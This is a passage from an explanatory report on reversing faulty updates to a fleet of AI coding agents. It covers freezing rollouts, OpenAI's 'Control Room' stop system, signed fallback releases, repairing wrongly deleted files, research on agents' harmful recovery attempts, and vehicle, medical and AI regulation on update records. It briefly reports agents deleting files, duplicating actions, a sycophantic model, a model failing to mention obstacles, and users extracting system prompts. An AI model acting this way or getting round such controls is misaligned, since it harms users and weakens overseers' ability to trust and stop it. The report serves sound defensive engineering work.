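CrowdStrike is the clearest exception, because withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Two of Claude Code's faults lasted for weeks because they looked like normal variation, whereas anyone who read Grok's replies could see something was wrong. The comparison is rough because the companies chose which times to report.

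### Five ways to respond

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of what a developer can do when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous. The developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. The paper also adapts a four-step process from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, act, then recover and learn from the incident.

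Their main concern was catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. They mention returning to an earlier version only briefly, and it is not one of their five categories. In one of their scenarios, companies discuss whether to roll other models back to less capable versions. Elsewhere they warn that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too, if it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. A behavioral regression is usually easier to deal with, because the previous version was acceptable before the update. The options for the example fleet are listed below from mildest to strongest, with rough estimates of how long each would take.

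| Response | Time to take effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the rollout | Seconds | Agents that already have the update keep misbehaving |
| Patch the prompt | An hour to a day | The patch is a new and barely tested update |
| Restrict tools | Minutes | Agents may find another way to do the same thing |
| Return to the old version | An hour to a day, or longer if machines must restart | Faults that the update had fixed come back |
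| Stop the agents | Under a minute | Tasks stop halfway, and developers lose a tool they rely on |

Freezing the rollout costs almost nothing, so the company should do it first, whatever else it decides.

A prompt patch can limit harm while the company prepares a better fix. OpenAI used one in April 2025, the night before it began to restore the previous GPT-4o. But patches can also cause harm. Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code's prompt to correct a new model's behavior, and they made the agent worse at coding despite weeks of testing. A patch written overnight gets a few hours of testing at most. The company should at least run its regression set on the patched version and try it on a small group for an hour. The manifest should also tie the patch to the new model, so that restoring the old model removes the patch.

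Restricting tools works well if the harm comes through one of them. However, a coding agent that loses its tool for deleting files can often delete them with an ordinary command, so the harness has to block the action itself, whichever tool the agent uses. A broader restriction lets agents read code and suggest changes but not carry them out, which resembles the limits on autonomy that O'Brien and colleagues list.

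#### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that can stop any of the company's research jobs that use a model. When a monitoring system finds a problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the check relies on stored permissions that are slightly out of date. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from these research jobs until it is working again.

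Control Room covers research, and OpenAI says its customer-facing services have their own way to take a model offline. A similar system would suit the example fleet. Its 100,000 agents together start only about 800 tasks in 35 seconds, so a fault that affects one task in 10,000 would probably spoil none of them.

The decision to stop takes much longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted in August for training runs and evaluations. OpenAI's monitoring tools are designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they must pause the run. An hour might therefore pass before anyone orders a stop. The rule is still a good one for the example company to copy, because nobody has to prove that an alert is real before acting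 on it.

Two details need to change for a fleet of coding agents. Cutting off the model's output doesn't end commands that an agent has already started, such as a script deleting old files, so the harness has to end those as well. Refusing every request when the control system fails would leave 100,000 developers without their agents, though it is reasonable in research. The company could instead let agents read files and suggest changes, as it does when a manifest expires.

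Developers also need to set conditions for restarting an agent they have stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, did further work on the model's alignment, began monitoring tasks from start to finish, and gave users more control.

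### A rollback that agents will accept

Protection against rollback attacks also blocks legitimate attempts to reinstall an old version. When a customer of Toradex, which makes small computers for industrial equipment, tried to reinstall a device's previous software from an SD card, the device rejected it. In Toradex's *Ability to Downgrade with Offline Updates*, an employee explains that the customer has to create a new update package containing the old version.

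The same solution works for agents. The company signs a new release that contains the old components and has a higher version number. The Update Framework already requires a higher version number and a full set of signatures for any change to the list of approved files, including a return to old files.

Uptane's *Best practices* advises carmakers against keeping the release counter the same for every version to make rollbacks easy. Rolling back to a version from before the counter went up therefore requires new signatures from the offline keys.

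Fetching signing keys during an incident is slow, so the example company should sign a fallback release in advance. Suppose harness 7.3, part of release 58, fixes a security flaw in harness 7.2. On the day the approvers sign release 58, they also sign release 59 as the fallback.

| | Release 57 | Release 58 | Release 59 (fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Old | New | Old |
| Prompt | 40 | 41 | 40 |
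| Harness | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Release counter | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Release 59 restores the old model and prompt but keeps the security fix. The company has already tested this combination, which it needed for machines that were waiting to switch models. An engineer on duty can now move agents to release 59 without asking for approval. An attacker who controlled the rollout service could do the same, but developers would only receive a tested release.

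Releases 58 and 59 have the same counter, so the company can move agents forward again if the alarm was false. If release 58 proves dangerous, the approvers sign release 60, which has the same components as release 59 and a counter of 13. Any agent that has installed release 60 will reject release 58. The approvers should also add a signed list of banned components, perhaps including prompt 41, so that nobody can include one in a later release by mistake. Agents that are switched off will not receive the list until they reconnect.

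The company also has to keep its file numbers from going backward. In Toradex's *Failed to update Director metadata*, several devices rejected a genuine update because they had stored a file numbered 13 and the new file's number was lower. An engineer suspected that the customer had set up the devices a second time, which restarted the count. The example company could cause the same problem by rebuilding its rollout service from an old backup during an incident, and its agents would then reject the fix.

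### Reversing release 58

Suppose release 58 has been at the 10% stage for two days when the company learns from developers' reports that it sometimes deletes a file it should have kept. The other 90% of the fleet is still on release 57. The company could proceed as follows.

1. The person in charge freezes the rollout, which takes effect within seconds.
2. Engineers have 30 minutes to show that the reports are a false alarm. If they can't, the reversal goes ahead.
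3. In the meantime, the harness requires the developer's approval before release 58 deletes any file. The agents can otherwise keep working.
4. The engineer on duty moves 100 agents to release 59 and watches them for ten minutes, then moves 1,000, then the rest. A rollback can cause an outage of its own. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore GPT-4o, partly to avoid introducing new problems.
5. Each harness checks the signatures, the release number and the counter, and switches before its next task. The harness program stays the same, so nobody has to restart it. Tasks that are already running finish on release 58 with the approval rule in force. If the fault were more dangerous, the harness would stop them and save a record of what they had done.
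6. The company checks the reports from all 10,000 agents until none of them is running release 58. A machine that was switched off has to change versions before its agent can start another task.
7. The approvers sign release 60, which bars release 58 for good.
8. A repair team looks for the files that release 58 deleted, and engineers add a task that reproduces the fault to the regression set.

Steps 1 to 5 might take two hours for most agents. If the fault had been in harness 7.3, step 5 would be much slower, because every machine would have to install another harness and restart it. The company would also have to fix the security flaw in harness 7.2 before going back to it, or accept the risk for a few days.

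### What the old version does not undo

Returning to the old version changes only what the agents do next. If an agent running release 58 emailed a customer, the customer may have already read the message, and deleting the company's copy won't undo that. Code changes are easier to reverse because version control keeps earlier states of a project. But if the agent merged a bad change, other developers may have since built on it, and removing it could break their work.

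The old version will also read any notes that release 58 saved. One of them might be wrong, such as a note that a project's tests are safe to skip. The company should label every note with the release that wrote it and hide the suspect ones until someone has reviewed them. Deleting them all would lose things developers had asked the agent to remember.

The old version may also be unable to read the format of the notes. Apertis, a Linux system for electronic devices, handles a similar problem by having applications wait to convert their settings until the device has confirmed that a system upgrade works. Until then, the device can return to the previous system and still have the old settings. The example company could likewise keep its notes in the old format until release 58 has completed its 14 days of close monitoring.

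Conversations with release 58 may already be in the training data for the next model. OpenAI's experience with goblins shows that a habit can survive in a later model after the company removes its source. Because each task's log includes the manifest's hash, the example company can find everything release 58 produced and leave it out of training.

#### Tasks left half done

Stopping or switching an agent can leave a task partly finished, and the agent that resumes it may make things worse. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies a closely related situation, where an agent's own code fails after making some changes. It uses recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, email, payment and other apps. An agent might add an item to a shopping cart, save an address, and then hit an error before placing the order. It then rewrites its code and tries again, although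 the first two steps have already taken effect.

Trofimov and Novikov drew a random sample of 200 such cases from ten models and compared the apps' databases before and after. In 143 cases, they could confirm that the failed code had changed something and judge what the agent did next. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of them. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6%, with an uncertainty range of 15.6% to 34.4%. In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In the others, it deleted the user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. In all 30, the damage remained at the end of the run.

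These rates may not apply to current coding agents. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and most of the recent ones came from one small open-weight model. But in many of these errors the agent repeated finished steps, and any agent that takes over a task without knowing what is already done could easily do the same.

Payment systems often prevent duplicates by giving each operation an ID. If the same ID arrives twice, the system returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Trofimov and Novikov tried this in a pilot with 17 cases and found no clear reduction in harm, because the model generated a new ID when it repeated an operation. They also calculated that software that recognized repeats by their content would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 cases.

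The example company should therefore do more than tell the old version to continue. The harness can give it a list of the changes that release 58 completed and, if the task affects anything outside the project, ask the developer to confirm the next step.

#### Research on undoing agents' actions

Few systems can undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and some of those only restore the agent's own memory. Ways to reverse effects on the outside world, such as a payment, were even rarer.

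One approach is to prepare an action that undoes each step. *POLAR* (2026) describes how SagaLLM, a 2025 system, plans these actions when it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. If an agent has created a branch of a project and then opened a request to merge it, the software would close the request and then delete the branch. POLAR works out its recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect the sequence before approving.

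Other systems save the state of the agent's surroundings. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent's context and environment to the same earlier point but keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use. Another system, Planarian, saves local files and records an action that would undo each remote change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which compares recent designs, points out that this works only if such an action exists and succeeds. None of these designs removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services.

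Those effects are common. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, 115 got the least reversible rating on a five-level scale. In the paper, an action counts as fully reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state, the agent's user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

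These ratings are drafts and involve a lot of judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a less reversible level, and six moved to a more reversible one, so the drafts may have been too optimistic about reversibility.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased anything a colleague had added since. A safer method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The most capable method, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current file, then removed only the agent's edits. This worked when the colleague had changed a different paragraph. When the edits overlapped, the method left the file for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also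 destroyed a row someone else had added to it.

### Repairing 40 spoiled tasks

At the 10% stage, 10,000 agents do 400,000 tasks in two days. If release 58 wrongly deletes files in one task in 10,000, about 40 of those tasks are affected. Developers notice one in five, so the company has eight reports and has to find the other 32 cases. The 1% stage adds 160,000 tasks and about 16 more cases, so the search has to go back to the first day of the rollout.

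The repair team first looks for what the reported tasks have in common. Suppose each deletion happened while the agent was clearing temporary files. The team searches the logs of all 560,000 tasks for deletions during that step and finds 500. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 42 hours, or roughly one working day for five people.

The search will miss any file that release 58 deleted in some other way, and checking tasks at random is unlikely to find the rest. If three spoiled tasks remain, a random sample of 10,000 tasks has only about a 5% chance of including one. The company should therefore also ask every developer who had release 58 to look for missing files.

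If the harness saved a copy before each deletion, the team can restore most files. It should restore a file automatically only if nothing has taken the file's place. A developer who found the file missing may have written a new one with the same name, and the old copy would overwrite that work. In that case, the team sends the old copy to the developer, who decides what to keep. If no copy exists, the company can offer to help rebuild the file. Saving copies takes up disk space and means storing more of the customers' code, but the company can delete the copies after a month.

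### What has to be ready beforehand

The company can't arrange most of what it needs for a quick rollback once an incident has begun. Before release 58 goes out, it should have:

- **The old model, with enough servers to run it.** At the 10% stage, the old model still handles 90% of tasks, so taking back the rest adds only about 11% to its load. After full release, it may have no servers at all. The provider should keep enough of them available for the whole fleet during the 14 days of close watching, which could be expensive.
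- **A signed fallback release, with its own test results.**
- **Notes and session records that both versions can read.**
- **Copies of whatever the agents delete or overwrite.**
- **A named person with the authority to reverse the update, and a deputy.** They should not need an executive's permission, and the company should not penalize them for a reasonable false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues recommend putting one team in charge of the whole process, and suggest a security operations center, which typically has staff on duty at all hours.
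- **Recent practice.** Every few months, the company can return 1% of the fleet to the previous release on an ordinary day and measure how long it takes. In some rehearsals, the usual engineer should be unavailable.

Customers also need a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to state in their contracts that they may restrict or withdraw a model, and to agree in advance on what customers will use instead. A fallback matters most where an interruption could endanger people, as in emergency services.

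### When the old model retires

A rollback is impossible if the provider no longer runs the old model. The example company rents its models, so it should check the old one's retirement date before it starts moving the fleet. If the provider retires that model a week after release 58 reaches everyone, the company could not roll back when it discovered a fault in the second week. It could start the rollout earlier, ask the provider for an extension, or test a third model as the fallback.

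In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some users value particular models. Anthropic could therefore bring a retired model back, and researchers might still be able to study it. The promise would not help an operator in the middle of an incident, because stored weights can't answer requests until the provider has loaded them onto enough servers, with serving software and safety filters that still work with them. Anthropic did not promise to keep all its old models available to customers, noting that the cost of doing so grows with the number of models.

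Withdrawing a model gets harder as people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it, and worry that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model that other products relied on more heavily.

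### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT model menu, where it had been available for more than a year. Many users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth or felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would be able to choose it again, and by August 12 it was back in the menu for all of them, but not for free users. Altman acknowledged that removing models so suddenly had been a mistake.

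Some of the early complaints about GPT-5 had a technical cause. Altman said that the system that chooses between the model's faster and slower modes had been broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. OpenAI had to fix this fault and also respond to users' attachment to GPT-4o, but only the attachment required bringing the old model back. OpenAI could do so within days because it was still running GPT-4o for API customers.

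Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, just over two weeks later. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but given ChatGPT's size, that is probably several hundred thousand people, and many of them protested again.

Users' attachment to a version can also make a faulty update harder to withdraw. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and some people will miss almost any version that a company takes away. Their objections are a good reason to explain the change and give them time to adjust, but not to keep a harmful version.

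If people dislike a new version only because it is different, the company can offer the old one for a while without reversing the update for everyone. The example company could let developers choose release 59 for 60 days after release 58 reaches the whole fleet. Developers who chose it would keep the model and prompt they were used to, without the security flaw in the old harness.

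## Keeping records and giving notice of updates

Anthropic published its account of the three Claude Code faults after it had fixed all of them. Until then, customers like the engineering director at AMD had to work out from their own logs what had changed and when. If Anthropic had published a dated record of every update, they could have compared their logs with it.

### A record of release 58

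An outsider who reads an update's record should be able to judge whether releasing the update was reasonable, given what the company knew at the time. The company therefore has to write most of the record, including the pass marks for its tests, before the rollout starts. It can put a hash of the finished text in its public release log, which would expose any later edit. It can then add new events as separate dated entries. A record for the example fleet might look like this, with invented details.

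| Entry | Release 58 |
|---|---|
| What changed | New model ("coder-6b"), prompt 41 with six new lines, harness 7.3 |
| Why | The new model completes more tasks, the new lines correct some of its habits, and harness 7.3 fixes a security flaw |
| Who approved it | The head of agent behavior and a security engineer, on November 6, 2026. Neither wrote any of the changes |
| Test results | Passed 880 of 1,000 tasks (pass mark 860, release 57 passed 850). Failed ten tasks that release 57 passed |
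| Gaps in the tests | No test of how the agent clears temporary files. Inconclusive results for database work |
| Objections | One tester found the agent too eager to tidy up folders. Colleagues could not reproduce this in three days, and the head of agent behavior let the release go ahead |
| Known faults | Tasks cost about 6% more |
| Stages | Shadow running November 9–10, staff November 11–12, volunteers November 13–15, 1% November 16–23, 10% from November 24 |
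| Fallback | Release 59. The provider will keep the old model running until March 31, 2027 |
| Later events | November 25: after eight reports of deleted files, the company froze the rollout and moved agents to release 59. November 27: release 60 barred release 58. December 2: the repair team had found 53 cases and restored 49 files |

The gaps in testing and the objections are the most informative entries in this record, though they are also the ones a company will be most tempted to leave out. They show that a tester had noticed the behavior that later deleted files, and that no test covered it. An outsider might still conclude that the company acted reasonably, since it waited three days and tried to reproduce the problem.

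A small prompt edit needs the same entries, though most can be one line each. In an emergency, the engineer on duty can write the record up to a day after the release. The record should refer to affected tasks by number and leave out customers' code.

### Updates to cars

Carmakers already have to keep records of this kind. UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021), which took effect in January 2021, regulates software updates to vehicles. In the EU, it has covered all new whole-vehicle type approvals since July 2024, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. To get a type approval, which is official permission to sell a model of vehicle, a carmaker must first show that it manages updates properly. An approval authority audits the carmaker's processes and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years, which it can withdraw if the carmaker stops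 meeting the requirements.

The regulation's definition of a software update includes changes to configuration parameters, so a carmaker can't avoid the rules by classing a change as a setting. CrowdStrike's faulty file was classed that way and so skipped the staged release that the company's program code went through. An equivalent rule for agents would cover system prompts and effort levels.

For each update, the carmaker must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, the configuration before and after, and the vehicles that will receive it. It must confirm that the update is compatible with the last known configuration of those vehicles and has passed its tests. It must also record whether it asked an authority to approve the update. The regulation's list does not include known faults, objections or the stages of the rollout. The authority keeps the formal approval documents for at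 least ten years after production of that vehicle type ends, and the carmaker must keep any supporting material it showed the authority for just as long.

#### Identifying the software in a car

Carmakers can give the software covered by a particular UN regulation its own identification number, called an RXSWIN, where X is the regulation's number. Steering software, which Regulation No. 79 covers, would have an R79SWIN. The carmaker must change the number when a modification leads to a new or extended type approval. It also keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, with data such as hashes for checking them. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port and look it up. If the car doesn't store these numbers, the carmaker must declare its software versions to the authority and make those readable instead.

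According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the UN's vehicle forum adopted amendments to these rules in November 2025 by 42 votes to none. One interpretation submitted to a UN working group would require a separate number for each type approval that a carmaker assesses when updating registered vehicles, unless the carmaker plans no updates to the approved system.

The example company's manifest hash could serve the same purpose if the harness displayed it. A developer could then compare the hash with the public log to see which release the agent was running.

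#### Failed updates and notice to owners

If an over-the-air update fails or stops partway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish and, if necessary, recover. These rules deal with updates that don't install properly. For agents, the more important problem is an update that installs properly but makes behavior worse.

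Before an over-the-air update, the carmaker must be able to tell the vehicle's user what the update is for, what it will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during it. Afterward, the carmaker must be able to report whether the update succeeded and what changed. One notice can cover a group of similar updates, which would suit a company that edits its agent's prompt several times a week.

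The industry standard ISO 24089, *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), covers how an organization runs its updates. It requires a policy on what information to share inside and outside the organization, such as the reason for an update, its schedule and its possible effects on safety. An audit must check the organization's processes, but the organization can carry out the audit itself. The standard also requires a system that collects the results of each update campaign, including reports of success or failure from vehicles. It does not prescribe a particular technology, so a company that deploys AI agents could adopt most of these requirements with few changes.

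ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Human-machine interface (HMI) for over the air (OTA) software updates* (2026) specifies standard symbols to show drivers the stages of an update and a failure, where the symbols are needed to warn of a risk. In its example procedure, drivers can choose settings that skip the request for consent, unless the update requires the driver to do something first.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

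A maker of AI medical software may want to retrain it several times a year, but some changes need a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the software, and FDA reviews the two together. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one.

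A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them. The third assesses their likely benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The protocol could specify which scans the maker will use for testing and the minimum share of strokes the program must find. If the retrained program falls below that minimum, the maker can't release it under the plan.

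The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that makers must carry out the changes exactly as planned. The plans are optional, and most makers of AI devices don't use them, according to research reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers call this a missed opportunity to improve the devices.

#### Whether agents could have such plans

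A plan approved in advance could work for narrow changes to an agent. Suppose the example company often rewords the lines that tell its agent how to report finished work. An outside reviewer could approve a plan that lets the company edit only those lines and doesn't let it give the agent new permissions. Each edit would have to pass the whole regression set, with no task group's score falling by more than two percentage points, and then spend eight days at the 1% stage. The company would reverse any edit that triggered a stop rule.

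Replacing the model is much harder to plan for. A stroke detector has one main job, and its maker can measure most of what matters by counting missed strokes and false alarms. A coding agent does thousands of different things, and its operator doesn't know in advance which ones the next model will do differently, so a plan to "move to the provider's next model" doesn't specify what will change. The reviewer could approve a set of tests instead, but those tests would miss problems the company hadn't thought to test for. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o might well have passed the tests in a plan written that January, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

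The FDA's experience offers little guidance on language models. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency does not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, although in March 2026 it gave one such application a designation meant to speed up its development and review. The safest use of the idea would be to approve narrow prompt, tool and settings changes in advance and to have someone review the results each time the model changes. Because a plan can't list every emergency, it should always allow the company to pause the agent or return to a tested fallback.

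### AI law on changed models

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If the provider substantially modifies one, it must repeat the assessment that shows the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

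The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date and give operators enough information to understand what a model can and can't do, but they don't have to warn users before changing the model.

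Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, a company that signs the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models. The company must update the report if a change seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The code's examples of such changes include further training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish a new risk assessment before releasing it. The updated report lists what has changed and why, but the company doesn't have to publish it in full.

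An operator can also become a model's provider under the Act by modifying the model. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Rewriting a system prompt involves no training, so it falls below this threshold however much it changes the agent.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, a phrase the law doesn't define. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or injuries in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents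 to the state within 15 days, but a chatbot flattering its users or an agent deleting a few dozen files would not qualify.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 mentions system prompts. The EU code calls for companies to include the system prompt in their report to the AI Office, but its examples of important changes don't include prompt edits. The AI Office could therefore hold a prompt that is months out of date. A prompt edit might require a new report if it greatly increased a serious risk, but an ordinary edit would not. These rules would not clearly have required Anthropic to tell users that it had added the length limits to Claude Code's prompt.

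### What providers tell users

In the absence of such a rule, providers decide for themselves what to disclose about most updates.

| Form of notice | A useful example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | OpenAI's API changelog gave the date when compaction moved to the background and told customers how to keep the old behavior | Usually test results and known faults |
| Published prompts | Anthropic logs prompt changes for its Claude apps | Tool descriptions and the reasons for most edits |
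| System cards | OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 covers the model's failure to mention obstacles | Later changes to the prompt or harness |
| Retirement notices | Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models | Any guarantee that the replacement will behave the same way |
| Incident reports | Anthropic gave dates, causes and affected models for the three Claude Code faults | When staff first noticed each fault |

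Incident reports most closely resemble the record for release 58, but companies publish them only after harm has occurred, and only for incidents they think deserve one. Release notes come out early enough to be useful but often contain little detail, as OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o update. System cards contain the most test results, but a provider may publish one for a model and then edit the agent's prompt many times before publishing the next.

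The same company can also be more open about one product than another. OpenAI's changelog for developers is fairly detailed, while ChatGPT users had about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final removal. Even good documentation helps only people who know to look for it. An operator who uses an alias may not notice that the model has changed, and so have no reason to read the new system card.

### How much to publish

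The best argument for publishing the whole record is that outsiders find faults that staff miss. Users spotted the February 2025 line in Grok's prompt because they could read it. Operators could also save days of searching if they knew the date of every change. Publishing the record would also make it harder for a company to steer users' opinions in secret.

Companies are right that publishing a prompt helps attackers, who can see which instructions they have to get around. But hiding the prompt is weak protection, since users have often gotten models to reveal their prompts. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. If publishing a prompt would put customers in danger, the company should move the protection into the harness, which can block a forbidden command whatever the model writes.

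Publishing known faults is riskier. If the company announced the flaw in harness 7.2 while most machines were still running it, attackers could use the announcement to target those machines. The company should withhold the details until most of the fleet has the fix, but set a deadline of perhaps 90 days so the delay doesn't become permanent.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to hide most prompts. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its apps, and xAI released those for its coding agent along with the source code, so at least two competitors have judged the risk acceptable. There is a better case for keeping test tasks secret, because they cost money to write and lose their value if they end up in a model's training data. The company can publish its scores and describe what each test measures without releasing the tasks.

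Publicity could also make testers less honest in what they record, since they may not write down an objection they expect to see quoted in a lawsuit. Vehicle regulation offers a useful compromise, because carmakers must show the authority enough to check their work, and the authority keeps their trade secrets confidential. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

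For release 58, the example company could publish the changes, the full prompt, the reasons, the scores, the dates, the fallback and the later events. It would withhold the test tasks, the tester's objection and, for a while, the details of the security flaw, and would list these omissions in the public version. An outside auditor would see everything. Before their first task on the new release, developers would get a two-line notice in the harness reading "New model and instructions. Tasks may cost about 6% more," with a link to the rest.
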